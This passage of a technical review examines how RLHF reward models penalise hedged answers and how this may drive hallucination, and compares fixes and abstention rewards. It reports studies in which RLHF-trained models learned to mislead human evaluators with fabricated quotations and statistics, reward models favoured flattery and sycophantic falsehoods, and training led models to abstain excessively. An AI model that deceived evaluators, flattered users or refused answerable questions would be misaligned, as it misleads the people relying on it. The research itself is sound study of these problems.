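The same researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two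 other datasets. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Neither analysis shows that raters reward confidence itself.

The study most relevant to hedging, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), searched four preference datasets for hedges and for emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, hedged text won 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Plain text also beat emphatic text, by 9%.

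So the raters mildly disliked hedges but did not favor expressions of certainty. The difference between disliking hedges and favoring certainty may not matter much in practice, because people take a plain statement as a confident one. When Zhou and colleagues asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer or look it up, they relied on plain and emphatic answers equally often, nearly 90% of the time.

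These figures don't reflect whether the hedged texts were correct. One of the four datasets also appears from its name to be synthetic, so its labels may not come from people. None of the three studies had raters choose between two copies of the same answer, one with a hedge and one without. That comparison would separate a dislike of hedging from a dislike of worse answers.

### Reward models penalise hedges more heavily

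Researchers can easily make this comparison on a reward model by adding words to an answer and seeing how the score changes. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a reward model trained on the same four datasets, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They asked for the capital of a country and scored only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

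A reward gap of 5.89 between the plain and hedged versions converts to a predicted 99.7% chance that a person would prefer the plain one. The raters' actual preference was far weaker. The comparison is loose because "I think it's" was scored with no answer after it, which is an odd input. Still, it suggests that a reward model can turn a slight preference in its training data into a near-certain one.

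In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on RewardBench, a test set that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response. They added an instruction to state confidence from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the high-confidence copy, even for the worse responses. When the better response had a low score and the worse response had a high one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

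The random scores contained no information about quality, so a good reward model should have used them only together with its own assessment of the answer. Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally contain no such scores, so human raters can't have taught this bias directly. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps ordinary confident language or the high numbers themselves.

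Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that the problem persists in newer reward models, including the one then leading the public ranking, RewardBench2. They began by defining how a reward model that knows the answer should rank four replies. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for an added expression of uncertainty, the ideal order is

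$$r(C)\ \ge\ r(C+U)\ \ge\ r(I+U)\ \ge\ r(I)$$

An unhedged correct answer should score highest and an unhedged wrong one lowest. The hedge was always "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". The questions came from four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning.

In 19 of the 20 combinations of five reward models and four tests, the model tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge. The exception was one model on one set of general-knowledge questions. In school mathematics, the leading reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B, preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the model preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged correct one more than half the time. Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

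The penalty for hedging also barely depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a correct answer without the hedge 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. If the preference reflected a judgment that the hedge was unnecessary, it should be much weaker when the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

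*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of people and reward models on the same texts. The researchers rewrote responses to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, heavier in jargon or more like a list, and asked three people to judge each pair. Across the five features, the average correlation was −0.12 with people's choices, so people slightly disliked these features, and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of raters on more than half of the pairs.

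The training data may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of two responses contained jargon, raters chose that response 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models turn small imbalances like this into strong preferences.

Vagueness is different from hedging, though. "Exercise supports health" is vague but expresses no doubt, and little in it could be false. A reward model that gives higher scores to vague text could therefore train an uncertain model to produce generalities instead of confident, specific guesses. The model would then make fewer false statements, but it would be no more likely to indicate when it is uncertain.

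Anthropic trained the reward model for Claude 2 on both human and AI judgments. Sharma and colleagues found that it scored a persuasive falsehood above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the falsehood, although the falsehood still scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure is therefore largely due to the corrections lacking explanations. Similarly, "I don't know" might score higher if the response also gave the relevant information the language model does have and suggested where to look.

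### Correcting the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two changes to RLHF, both for PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The first, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on responses with random confidence scores attached. If $y_w$ is the response that raters preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the extra training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w,\text{high})-r(y_w,\text{low})\big)-\log\sigma\big(r(y_l,\text{low})-r(y_l,\text{high})\big)$$

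The first term trains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred responses, and the second to favour low confidence on rejected ones.

The other change, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and then adjusts it:

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of recent rewards and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 above the average gains another point if $s$ is 1 and loses a point if $s$ is 0. The effect reverses for an answer that scores 1 below the average.

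Neither method requires labels showing which answers are true. This makes both easier to apply, but it also means that they tie confidence to predicted approval. If people like a false answer, the model gets a higher reward for stating it confidently. PPO-C's adjustment is also linear in $s$, so the highest reward always comes from stating either full confidence or none, even when the model is 60% sure.

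Even so, calibration improved. Leng and colleagues trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, and tested them on six question sets. When Llama3-8B answered directly, without writing out its reasoning, its average expected calibration error was 0.41 with ordinary PPO, 0.37 with PPO-M and 0.33 with PPO-C. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 54.1%, 54.4% and 53.6%. The remaining calibration errors were large. In school mathematics, the model got only about one answer in ten right without written reasoning, and its calibration error was at least 0.80 under every method, so it still expressed near-certainty in almost every answer. With written reasoning, PPO-C cut the error on the same test from 0.26 to 0.15, and accuracy rose from 73.9% to 76.4%.

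Leng and colleagues tested whether the corrections weakened the models' other abilities using two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, both judged by a language model. The row for added prompts shows ordinary PPO with the same requests for confidence scores but no correction to the reward.

| Training | Llama3-8B: MT-Bench | Llama3-8B: Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | Mistral-7B: Arena-Hard |
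|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 7.34 | 10.0 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| PPO | 8.00 | 14.6 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| PPO with added prompts | 7.81 | 13.4 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| PPO-M | 8.05 | 14.1 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
| PPO-C | 7.87 | 13.7 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Compared with ordinary PPO, the corrected models scored higher in three of four cases on MT-Bench and lower in three of four on Arena-Hard. No Arena-Hard score fell by more than 0.9 points, and with 500 questions, differences that small may well be noise. For Llama3-8B, the added prompts alone lowered both scores. Leng and colleagues attribute this to the same instruction being repeated in many training examples. Both corrections recovered some of the loss.

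This is some of the best evidence from RLHF that calibration can improve without much loss of ability. It doesn't show whether people prefer better-calibrated answers, because neither benchmark asks the model to state its confidence and no person judged the replies.

Fein and colleagues tried a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers before it computes a score. They averaged these lists for hedged answers and for the same answers without the hedge, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They removed that direction from every answer's list before scoring it. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy falls when the correct answer contains a hedge. It also shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers a wider range of tasks.

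| Reward model | Fall in accuracy, before → after correction | RewardBench2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 26.4% → 24.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 69.8% → 69.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 85.4% → 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 79.8% → 79.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 89.4% → 89.3% |

The correction almost eliminated the penalty, and only the oldest model, which already performed poorly, lost more than a fraction of a point on RewardBench2. The correction also made the reward depend on whether the reward model could identify the correct answer. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the unhedged correct answer 65.4% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 33.7% when it couldn't. It preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer 47.1% of the time, up from 2.4% but still far below the ideal of nearly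 100%.

The technique worked less reliably on stated confidence levels. Fein and colleagues measured how strongly a reward model's preference for "high" over "low" confidence correlated with its ability to answer the question. Fully removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The correction seems to have removed some useful information the Llama model had about its own reliability. A half-strength correction left the Llama model's correlation unchanged.

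Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added training examples in which a response with an unwanted feature was rejected. The reward models' disagreement with people about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but their disagreement about flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because they already favored flattery less than people did. Overall disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias tends to shift training pressure towards other flaws. For example, a model that can no longer gain reward by sounding sure might gain it by writing longer responses. Fein and colleagues did not train any language model with their corrected rewards, so it is unknown whether such a model would hallucinate less.

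### Good reasons to mark down a hedge

The preference for unhedged answers is partly justified. In Fein and colleagues' ideal ranking, a plain correct answer beats a hedged correct one, because unnecessary doubt wastes the reader's time. The problem is a penalty for hedging so large that an unhedged wrong answer beats a hedged correct one.

Raters who can't check the facts can also use hedging as evidence of an answer's quality. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that when models hedged without being asked to, their answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged answers. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions, where hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. A rater who picks the unhedged answer when in doubt will therefore be right more often than one who picks at random.

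This could explain the small preference that Zhou and colleagues found in human data, but not reward models' preference between two copies of the same answer, which are equally correct. It is also a weak rule for raters to rely on, since about three quarters of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had no hedge.

Raters also respond to instructions, as InstructGPT's hedging suggests. In Hosking and colleagues' study, raters' overall scores reflected nearly every kind of error more closely when they had to look for specific errors first. The preference for confident answers therefore depends partly on how developers set up the rating task. Developers could give raters more time, supply a reference answer, or have specialists judge specialist questions. Instructions can also help reward models. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation,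 Claude 2's reward model selected less sycophantic answers.

Some recorded choices also probably don't reflect a settled preference. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who compared texts that differed mainly in jargon, liked jargon less than the raters in the training data, who compared texts that differed in many ways at once. Hosking and colleagues mixed in responses that belonged to a different prompt, and crowdworkers marked them as less factual as well as irrelevant, despite instructions to judge factuality and relevance separately. A bad first impression seems to affect a rater's other judgments. If a hedge creates such an impression, a rater may mark down the answer's facts without having decided that hedging is bad.

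### Would users leave a chatbot that often abstains?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in The Conversation in September 2025 that raters' preference for confident answers simply reflects what users want. In the essay, which Live Science carries as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing expects that users "would likely abandon such systems rapidly" if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* reports his second argument, that companies have little financial reason to measure uncertainty because doing so could require much more computation.

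Xing calls 30% a conservative estimate based on OpenAI's analysis of training data. But that analysis covers only facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and doesn't estimate how many ordinary requests a model should decline. People also ask chatbots to draft letters, fix code and explain well-known ideas, so a model could decline most questions on a hard test like SimpleQA, as GPT-5-mini did, and still seldom decline in everyday use.

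A chatbot can also give its best guess and label it as one. Zhou and colleagues suggest adjusting caution to the context, tolerating more overconfidence in entertainment than in critical work. This would answer part of Xing's objection, but the chatbot would have to judge how much an error matters to each user.

Experiments with users partly support Xing. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a game in which an AI named the capitals of obscure countries. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, participants soon learned to use the hedges and made the right choice 97% of the time. For another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. That group made the right choice only 86% of the time in the remaining 30 rounds,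 even though the AI's confidence was accurate by then. In a group where the AI instead hedged five correct answers early on, the rate recovered to 98%.

Confident errors therefore did more lasting damage to users' trust than excessive caution did. But each group had only 25 people, and the researchers had told them exactly how many points they would lose for an error. Someone chatting for fun faces no such penalty for believing a false answer and may have less patience with hedges.

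Misplaced hedges can also lead people to reject correct answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people decided whether to accept an AI partner's answers. When the researchers hedged all the wrong answers and no others, acceptance of the wrong answers fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct answers hardly changed. When the hedges came from the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of them were on wrong answers. Acceptance of these wrong answers fell less, from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the correct answers the AI had hedged fell from 87% to 49%. The sample was small, and the overall effects of the AI's own hedges were not statistically significant. Still, the figures suggest that Xing's worry applies most to models that are poor at recognising their own errors. Neither experiment let participants switch to a more confident chatbot, so neither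 tests his prediction that users would leave.

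## Models compared before and after reinforcement learning

A reward model's bias towards confident answers matters only if the language models trained with it also become more confident. The most direct test is to measure the same model before and after reinforcement learning. However, training also changes the length and tone of answers and how closely the model follows instructions, so researchers can rarely trace a difference in hallucination to one feature of the reward.

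### InstructGPT at each stage

Ouyang and colleagues measured hallucination on customer requests that supplied all the necessary information, such as an article to summarise. Contractors marked a reply as a hallucination if it added information that wasn't in the input. The rate was 41% for GPT-3 and 21% for InstructGPT, which looks like evidence that RLHF halves hallucination.

But two stages of training separate GPT-3 from InstructGPT. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, also reports a hallucination rate of 7.8% for the supervised model, which had only learned to imitate the contractors' example answers. The announcement puts InstructGPT at 17.2% instead of 21%, but on either figure the rate more than doubled during reinforcement learning. The whole improvement over GPT-3 therefore came from imitation, and RLHF reversed part of it.

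One possible reason is that OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training and asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The supervised model may also have written shorter replies, which have fewer opportunities for made-up claims. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the supervised model gave very short or degenerate replies in a separate test for toxic language. However, Lin, Gao and colleagues found in *FLAME* that supervised training on more factual answers doesn't necessarily make a model more factual.

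Because these requests supplied the facts, the rates are weak evidence about what a model does when it lacks the facts. TruthfulQA is closer to that situation. It has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception, and "I have no comment" counts as true but not as informative. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. In the two right-hand columns, the prompt also included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.

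| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to be cautious | True and informative, told to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% | 43.8% | 24.2% |
| Supervised | 51.5% | 27.1% | 85.2% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 75.5% | 75.2% | 94.4% | 58.8% |
| RLHF with pretraining data (InstructGPT) | 71.2% | 68.9% | 61.0% | 31.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, about a quarter of the supervised model's replies were true but uninformative. RLHF almost eliminated such replies and cut false ones from 48.5% to 24.5%. It had the opposite effect on summaries and similar tasks.

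The instruction also made the RLHF model without pretraining data more cautious. Its false replies fell from 24.5% to 5.6%, and its true and informative replies fell by 16 points. InstructGPT gave more false replies with the same instruction than without it. The combination of the instruction and example questions may have caused this, because InstructGPT did better with the instruction alone (81.5% true, 49.4% true and informative).

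### Which stage caused the alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues also published benchmark scores for every stage. These are for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few worked examples in the prompt.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
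| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Supervised training lowered no score on these tests by more than five points. Reinforcement learning then lowered four of the scores by between 8 and 14 points. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, most of the decline on DROP came in the supervised stage, when the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8.

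To mix pretraining into the reinforcement learning, which reduced these losses, Ouyang and colleagues added to the objective the term

$$\gamma\,\log \pi(x)$$

averaged over passages $x$ from the pretraining data. It rewards the model for still predicting that text well, and a weight $\gamma$ of 27.8 worked at every model size. Contractors' preferences hardly changed.

These figures suggest that InstructGPT's benchmark losses are more likely a result of forgetting than of its improved truthfulness. The supervised stage brought the large fall in invented information and lowered scores on the tests above only slightly. The gain on TruthfulQA came with RLHF, but adding pretraining data restored most of the lost points and kept most of that gain, at least with the ordinary prompt.

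The SQuADv2 and QuAC prompts include an instruction to answer "Not in background" or "I don't know" when the passage lacks the answer, so a change in how often the model abstains could account for part of the drop. The published scores don't separate abstentions from errors.

### Calibration before and after RLHF

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration. It uses the probabilities GPT-4 gave to the options A, B, C and D on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, as the model's confidence. The pretrained model had an expected calibration error of 0.007, which is nearly perfect. After post-training, which included RLHF, the error was 0.074.

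GPT-4's TruthfulQA score rose substantially after RLHF, and its average on multiple-choice exams barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. However, post-training made the probabilities it assigned to its answers less reliable.

A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that much of this kind of damage is easy to repair. Their RLHF model also looked badly calibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature, largely fixed it. Temperature $T$ changes each option's probability $p_i$ to

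$$p_i'=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. At 2.5, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, a 95% probability on one of two options falls to 76%. The ranking of the options never changes, so this repair doesn't affect accuracy on multiple-choice tests if the model picks the likeliest option.

The RLHF objective explains why probabilities become too extreme. If training ran all the way to its optimum, the tuned model would be

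$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for drift. Ouyang and colleagues found that values of $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 and the starting model gives two answers 70% and 30%. If the first answer's reward is higher by just 0.06, its odds rise by a factor of $e^3$, or about 20, and its probability goes to 98%. Yet a reward gap of 0.06 means that the reward model expects people to prefer the first answer only 51.5% of the time. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it moves in this direction. The resulting probability reflects how often the model will give an answer, and no longer how likely the answer is to be right.

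By the same formula, a single temperature can undo the damage if the reward rises in proportion to the logarithm of the starting probability, so that $r=k\log\pi_{\text{start}}$. The tuned model's probabilities are then proportional to the starting model's raised to the power $1+k/\beta$, and a temperature of $1+k/\beta$ restores the original. If the reward also depends on something else, such as a confident tone, no single temperature will work. Kadavath and colleagues' correction worked, which suggests that, on their tests, RLHF mostly exaggerated differences between options that were already in the starting model's probabilities.

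Chatbot users, however, see a model's words and not its probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues asked ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude to state how likely their answers were to be correct. On the TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA question sets, the stated figures were usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. Because many commercial models didn't reveal their probabilities, the researchers estimated them from how often an answer recurred in ten attempts.

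This is compatible with the damage to GPT-4's calibration because the two measures come from different outputs. A tuned model may give the same answer ten times out of ten, which implies 100% confidence, and still write "70%" when asked how confident it is. Tian and colleagues compared the two measures on models that had already been through RLHF. They didn't compare stated confidence before and after training, so their result doesn't show whether RLHF improved it. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than the tuned model's distorted probabilities and still worse calibrated than the pretrained model's probabilities.

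Reinforcement learning can also distort stated confidence, since reward models tend to score an answer higher when a high confidence figure follows it. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, tested five commercial models and found calibration errors in stated confidence of up to 44%. How the models expressed uncertainty also varied a lot with the subject and the conversation. Tian and colleagues' result therefore supports asking a model for its confidence, but not trusting the figure without checking it on similar questions.

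### Higher approval without more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors harder for people to notice. In their reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

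The researchers trained the reading model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on two reward models. One learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, and the other from people's judgments of arguments about such passages. The table compares the model's results on 250 questions per task before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
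|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the reading model still invented evidence, but more convincingly. In one case it fabricated quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Evaluators worked at least as hard on the tuned models' output. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

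The programming result concerns RL that rewarded correctness, as judged by a weak checker, rather than human preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward still correlated with human judgment at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. When they rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

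The reading results are more doubtful. In 2025, researchers trying to build on the study found serious problems in its code. During training, the reading model received only the first 482 tokens, or word pieces, of passages that averaged about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a judge, the researchers estimated that 86% to 89% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models received no passage at all, so the reward couldn't depend on whether an answer matched the text, which left little to reward except a persuasive argument.

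The researchers then repeated the experiment with the reward model based on Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both models, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering and added a check that quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in their rerun of the original set-up it had fallen slightly while the reward went up.

They also tried the shortened passages with the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts. The re-examination involved no human evaluators and reran only one of the three experiments. The researchers found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task, but they didn't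 test how much this mattered.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately restricted the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source, and that many developers without large budgets also shorten texts. This fairly describes some rating work, but their own evaluators had the passage, and a reward model without access to the source is much less reliable than a hurried person who has it. The study shows that a model can learn to persuade people when its reward can't detect errors, but it is weak evidence that RLHF has this effect when the reward model has the relevant information. The model also had to pick an answer every time, so the experiment doesn't test whether RLHF discourages "I don't know".

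### Correctness rewards and unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured abstention directly, but they used RL based on correctness rather than human feedback. They trained three Qwen models and one Llama model, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition math problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the prompts, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

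Researchers then tested the models on questions with no answer. Some were mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed or made vague, and others were factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Refusals fell for every model on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of one set of word problems before training and 8% after. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and 20%, and afterwards most models almost never refused.

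The researchers call this loss of refusals a "hallucination tax". It is expected from the arithmetic of accuracy scoring, but the reward didn't use human preferences, so the result doesn't show that RLHF has the same effect.

Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a point, reversed the effect in three of the four models. The last column is the average of the published scores on five sets of solvable math problems.

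| Model | Refusals, flawed word problems | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

Average accuracy fell by two to four points. The largest drops, of up to ten points, were on a set of only 40 competition problems, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also fell from 90% to 85% on 1,320 school problems. None of the Qwen models became less accurate on a set of 500 harder problems.

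The reward itself suggests where those points went. Let $q$ be the chance that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can tell, and $p$ its chance of solving the problem if there is an answer. Refusing earns $q$ on average, and answering earns $(1-q)\,p$. Refusing is therefore better when

$$p\ <\ \frac{q}{1-q}$$

If a model has no evidence about whether a problem is flawed, $q$ is the share of unanswerable problems in training. At a share of 10%, the model should refuse any problem that it has less than an 11% chance of solving, which gives up few correct answers. At 30% the cut-off rises to 43%, and at 50% the model should refuse every problem for which it has no such evidence.

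Shi and colleagues' experiments with other shares broadly fit this. A share of 1% did little. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for the Llama model. But the right share depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every share, perhaps because it was better at detecting flaws. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B hardly responded to a share of 10%, but at 30% it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions and kept its accuracy.

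The published results don't show whether the lost points reflect a loss of skill or refusals of solvable problems, which would lower accuracy under the scoring rule. Counting refusals on the solvable problems would show which. Faulty training data probably contributed to excessive refusals. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers checked a sample and found about 13% unsuitable, in some cases because the problem still had an answer. Training on problems that still have an answer rewards a model for refusing ones it could solve.

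Shi and colleagues interpret the high refusal rates on factual questions as a sign that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. The evidence for this is incomplete. Every solvable question in their tests was mathematical, so they didn't test whether a model that refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also refuse many answerable ones. They also counted only the exact reply "I don't know" in the required format, so some of the increase in refusals may come from learning the phrase.

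Noticing that a problem lacks a necessary fact is also different from noticing that the model itself doesn't know a fact. A question about a stranger's birthday has an answer even if the model doesn't know it, and this training gave no reward for "I don't know" whenever an answer existed. *TIAR* and similar methods instead give "I don't know" a higher reward than a wrong answer on questions that have answers.

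## Training models to say "I don't know"

RL that rewards only correct answers gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Since 2025, several groups have changed the reward so that "I don't know" scores higher than a wrong answer. Older methods such as R-Tuning and Alignment for Honesty trained models to imitate example replies that said "I don't know" to questions the models tended to get wrong.

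Training with the new rewards usually produces fewer correct answers than training for accuracy alone. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the missing answers were lucky guesses, answers the model knew but withheld, or answers it can no longer work out. The most useful experiments therefore also count abstentions, force the trained model to answer, or test it on unrelated tasks.

### The three-way reward

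Suppose a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $r$ and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-\lambda(1-p)$ on average. This beats abstaining when

$$p-\lambda(1-p)\ >\ r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ >\ \frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $r=0$, this is the correctness threshold from exams with negative marking. The most common choice is $r=0$ and $\lambda=1$, which puts the threshold at 50%. Raising $r$ to 0.3 moves it to 65%, and lowering $r$ to −0.25 moves it to 37.5%. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is $r$.

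A rough calculation helps show whether the missing correct answers were guesses. Suppose a model trained for accuracy answers all 100 questions and gets 60 right, while a model trained with the three-way reward gets 55 right and abstains on 25. The second model has 5 fewer correct answers, so it would have been right on about 20% of the questions it skipped. With a threshold of 50%, those guesses were worth giving up. A figure of 70% would instead suggest that the model abstains too often or has lost ability. The calculation is approximate because the two models may also differ on the questions both answer.

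### Why training can end in silence

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO. For each training question, the model writes a group of replies, often eight. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

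If the model gives seven wrong answers to a hard question and abstains once, with $r=0$ and $\lambda=1$, the average reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The abstention's normalized reward is +2.6 and each wrong answer's is −0.4, so training makes abstention much likelier. Once the model abstains in all eight replies, every reward equals the average, so the normalized rewards are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Training can't reward answering until the model tries an answer and gets it right. A model that never abstains has the same problem, because training can't reward an abstention that never occurs.

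*KARL* reports one training run in which the model came to abstain on every question and another in which it stopped abstaining altogether. Early in training, among groups of replies that mixed abstentions with other responses, the most common kind contained only abstentions and wrong answers. In such a group, training favours abstention if it earns even slightly more reward than a wrong answer. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. In the other run, the first stage rewarded only correct answers, and the model stopped abstaining. The second stage rewarded abstention where appropriate, but the model never abstained and so never received that reward. It finished with 55.5% of answers correct and 44.5% wrong.

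Silence can also spread from hard questions to easy ones, because the same parameters govern both. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analysed why the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent this. Let $s$ be the probability that the model answers instead of abstaining, and let $v$ be the log-odds of answering. With $r=0$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, training pushes $v$ on a given question by an amount proportional to

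$$s(1-s)\,\big[\,p-\lambda(1-p)-\beta\,(v-v_{\text{start}})\,\big]$$

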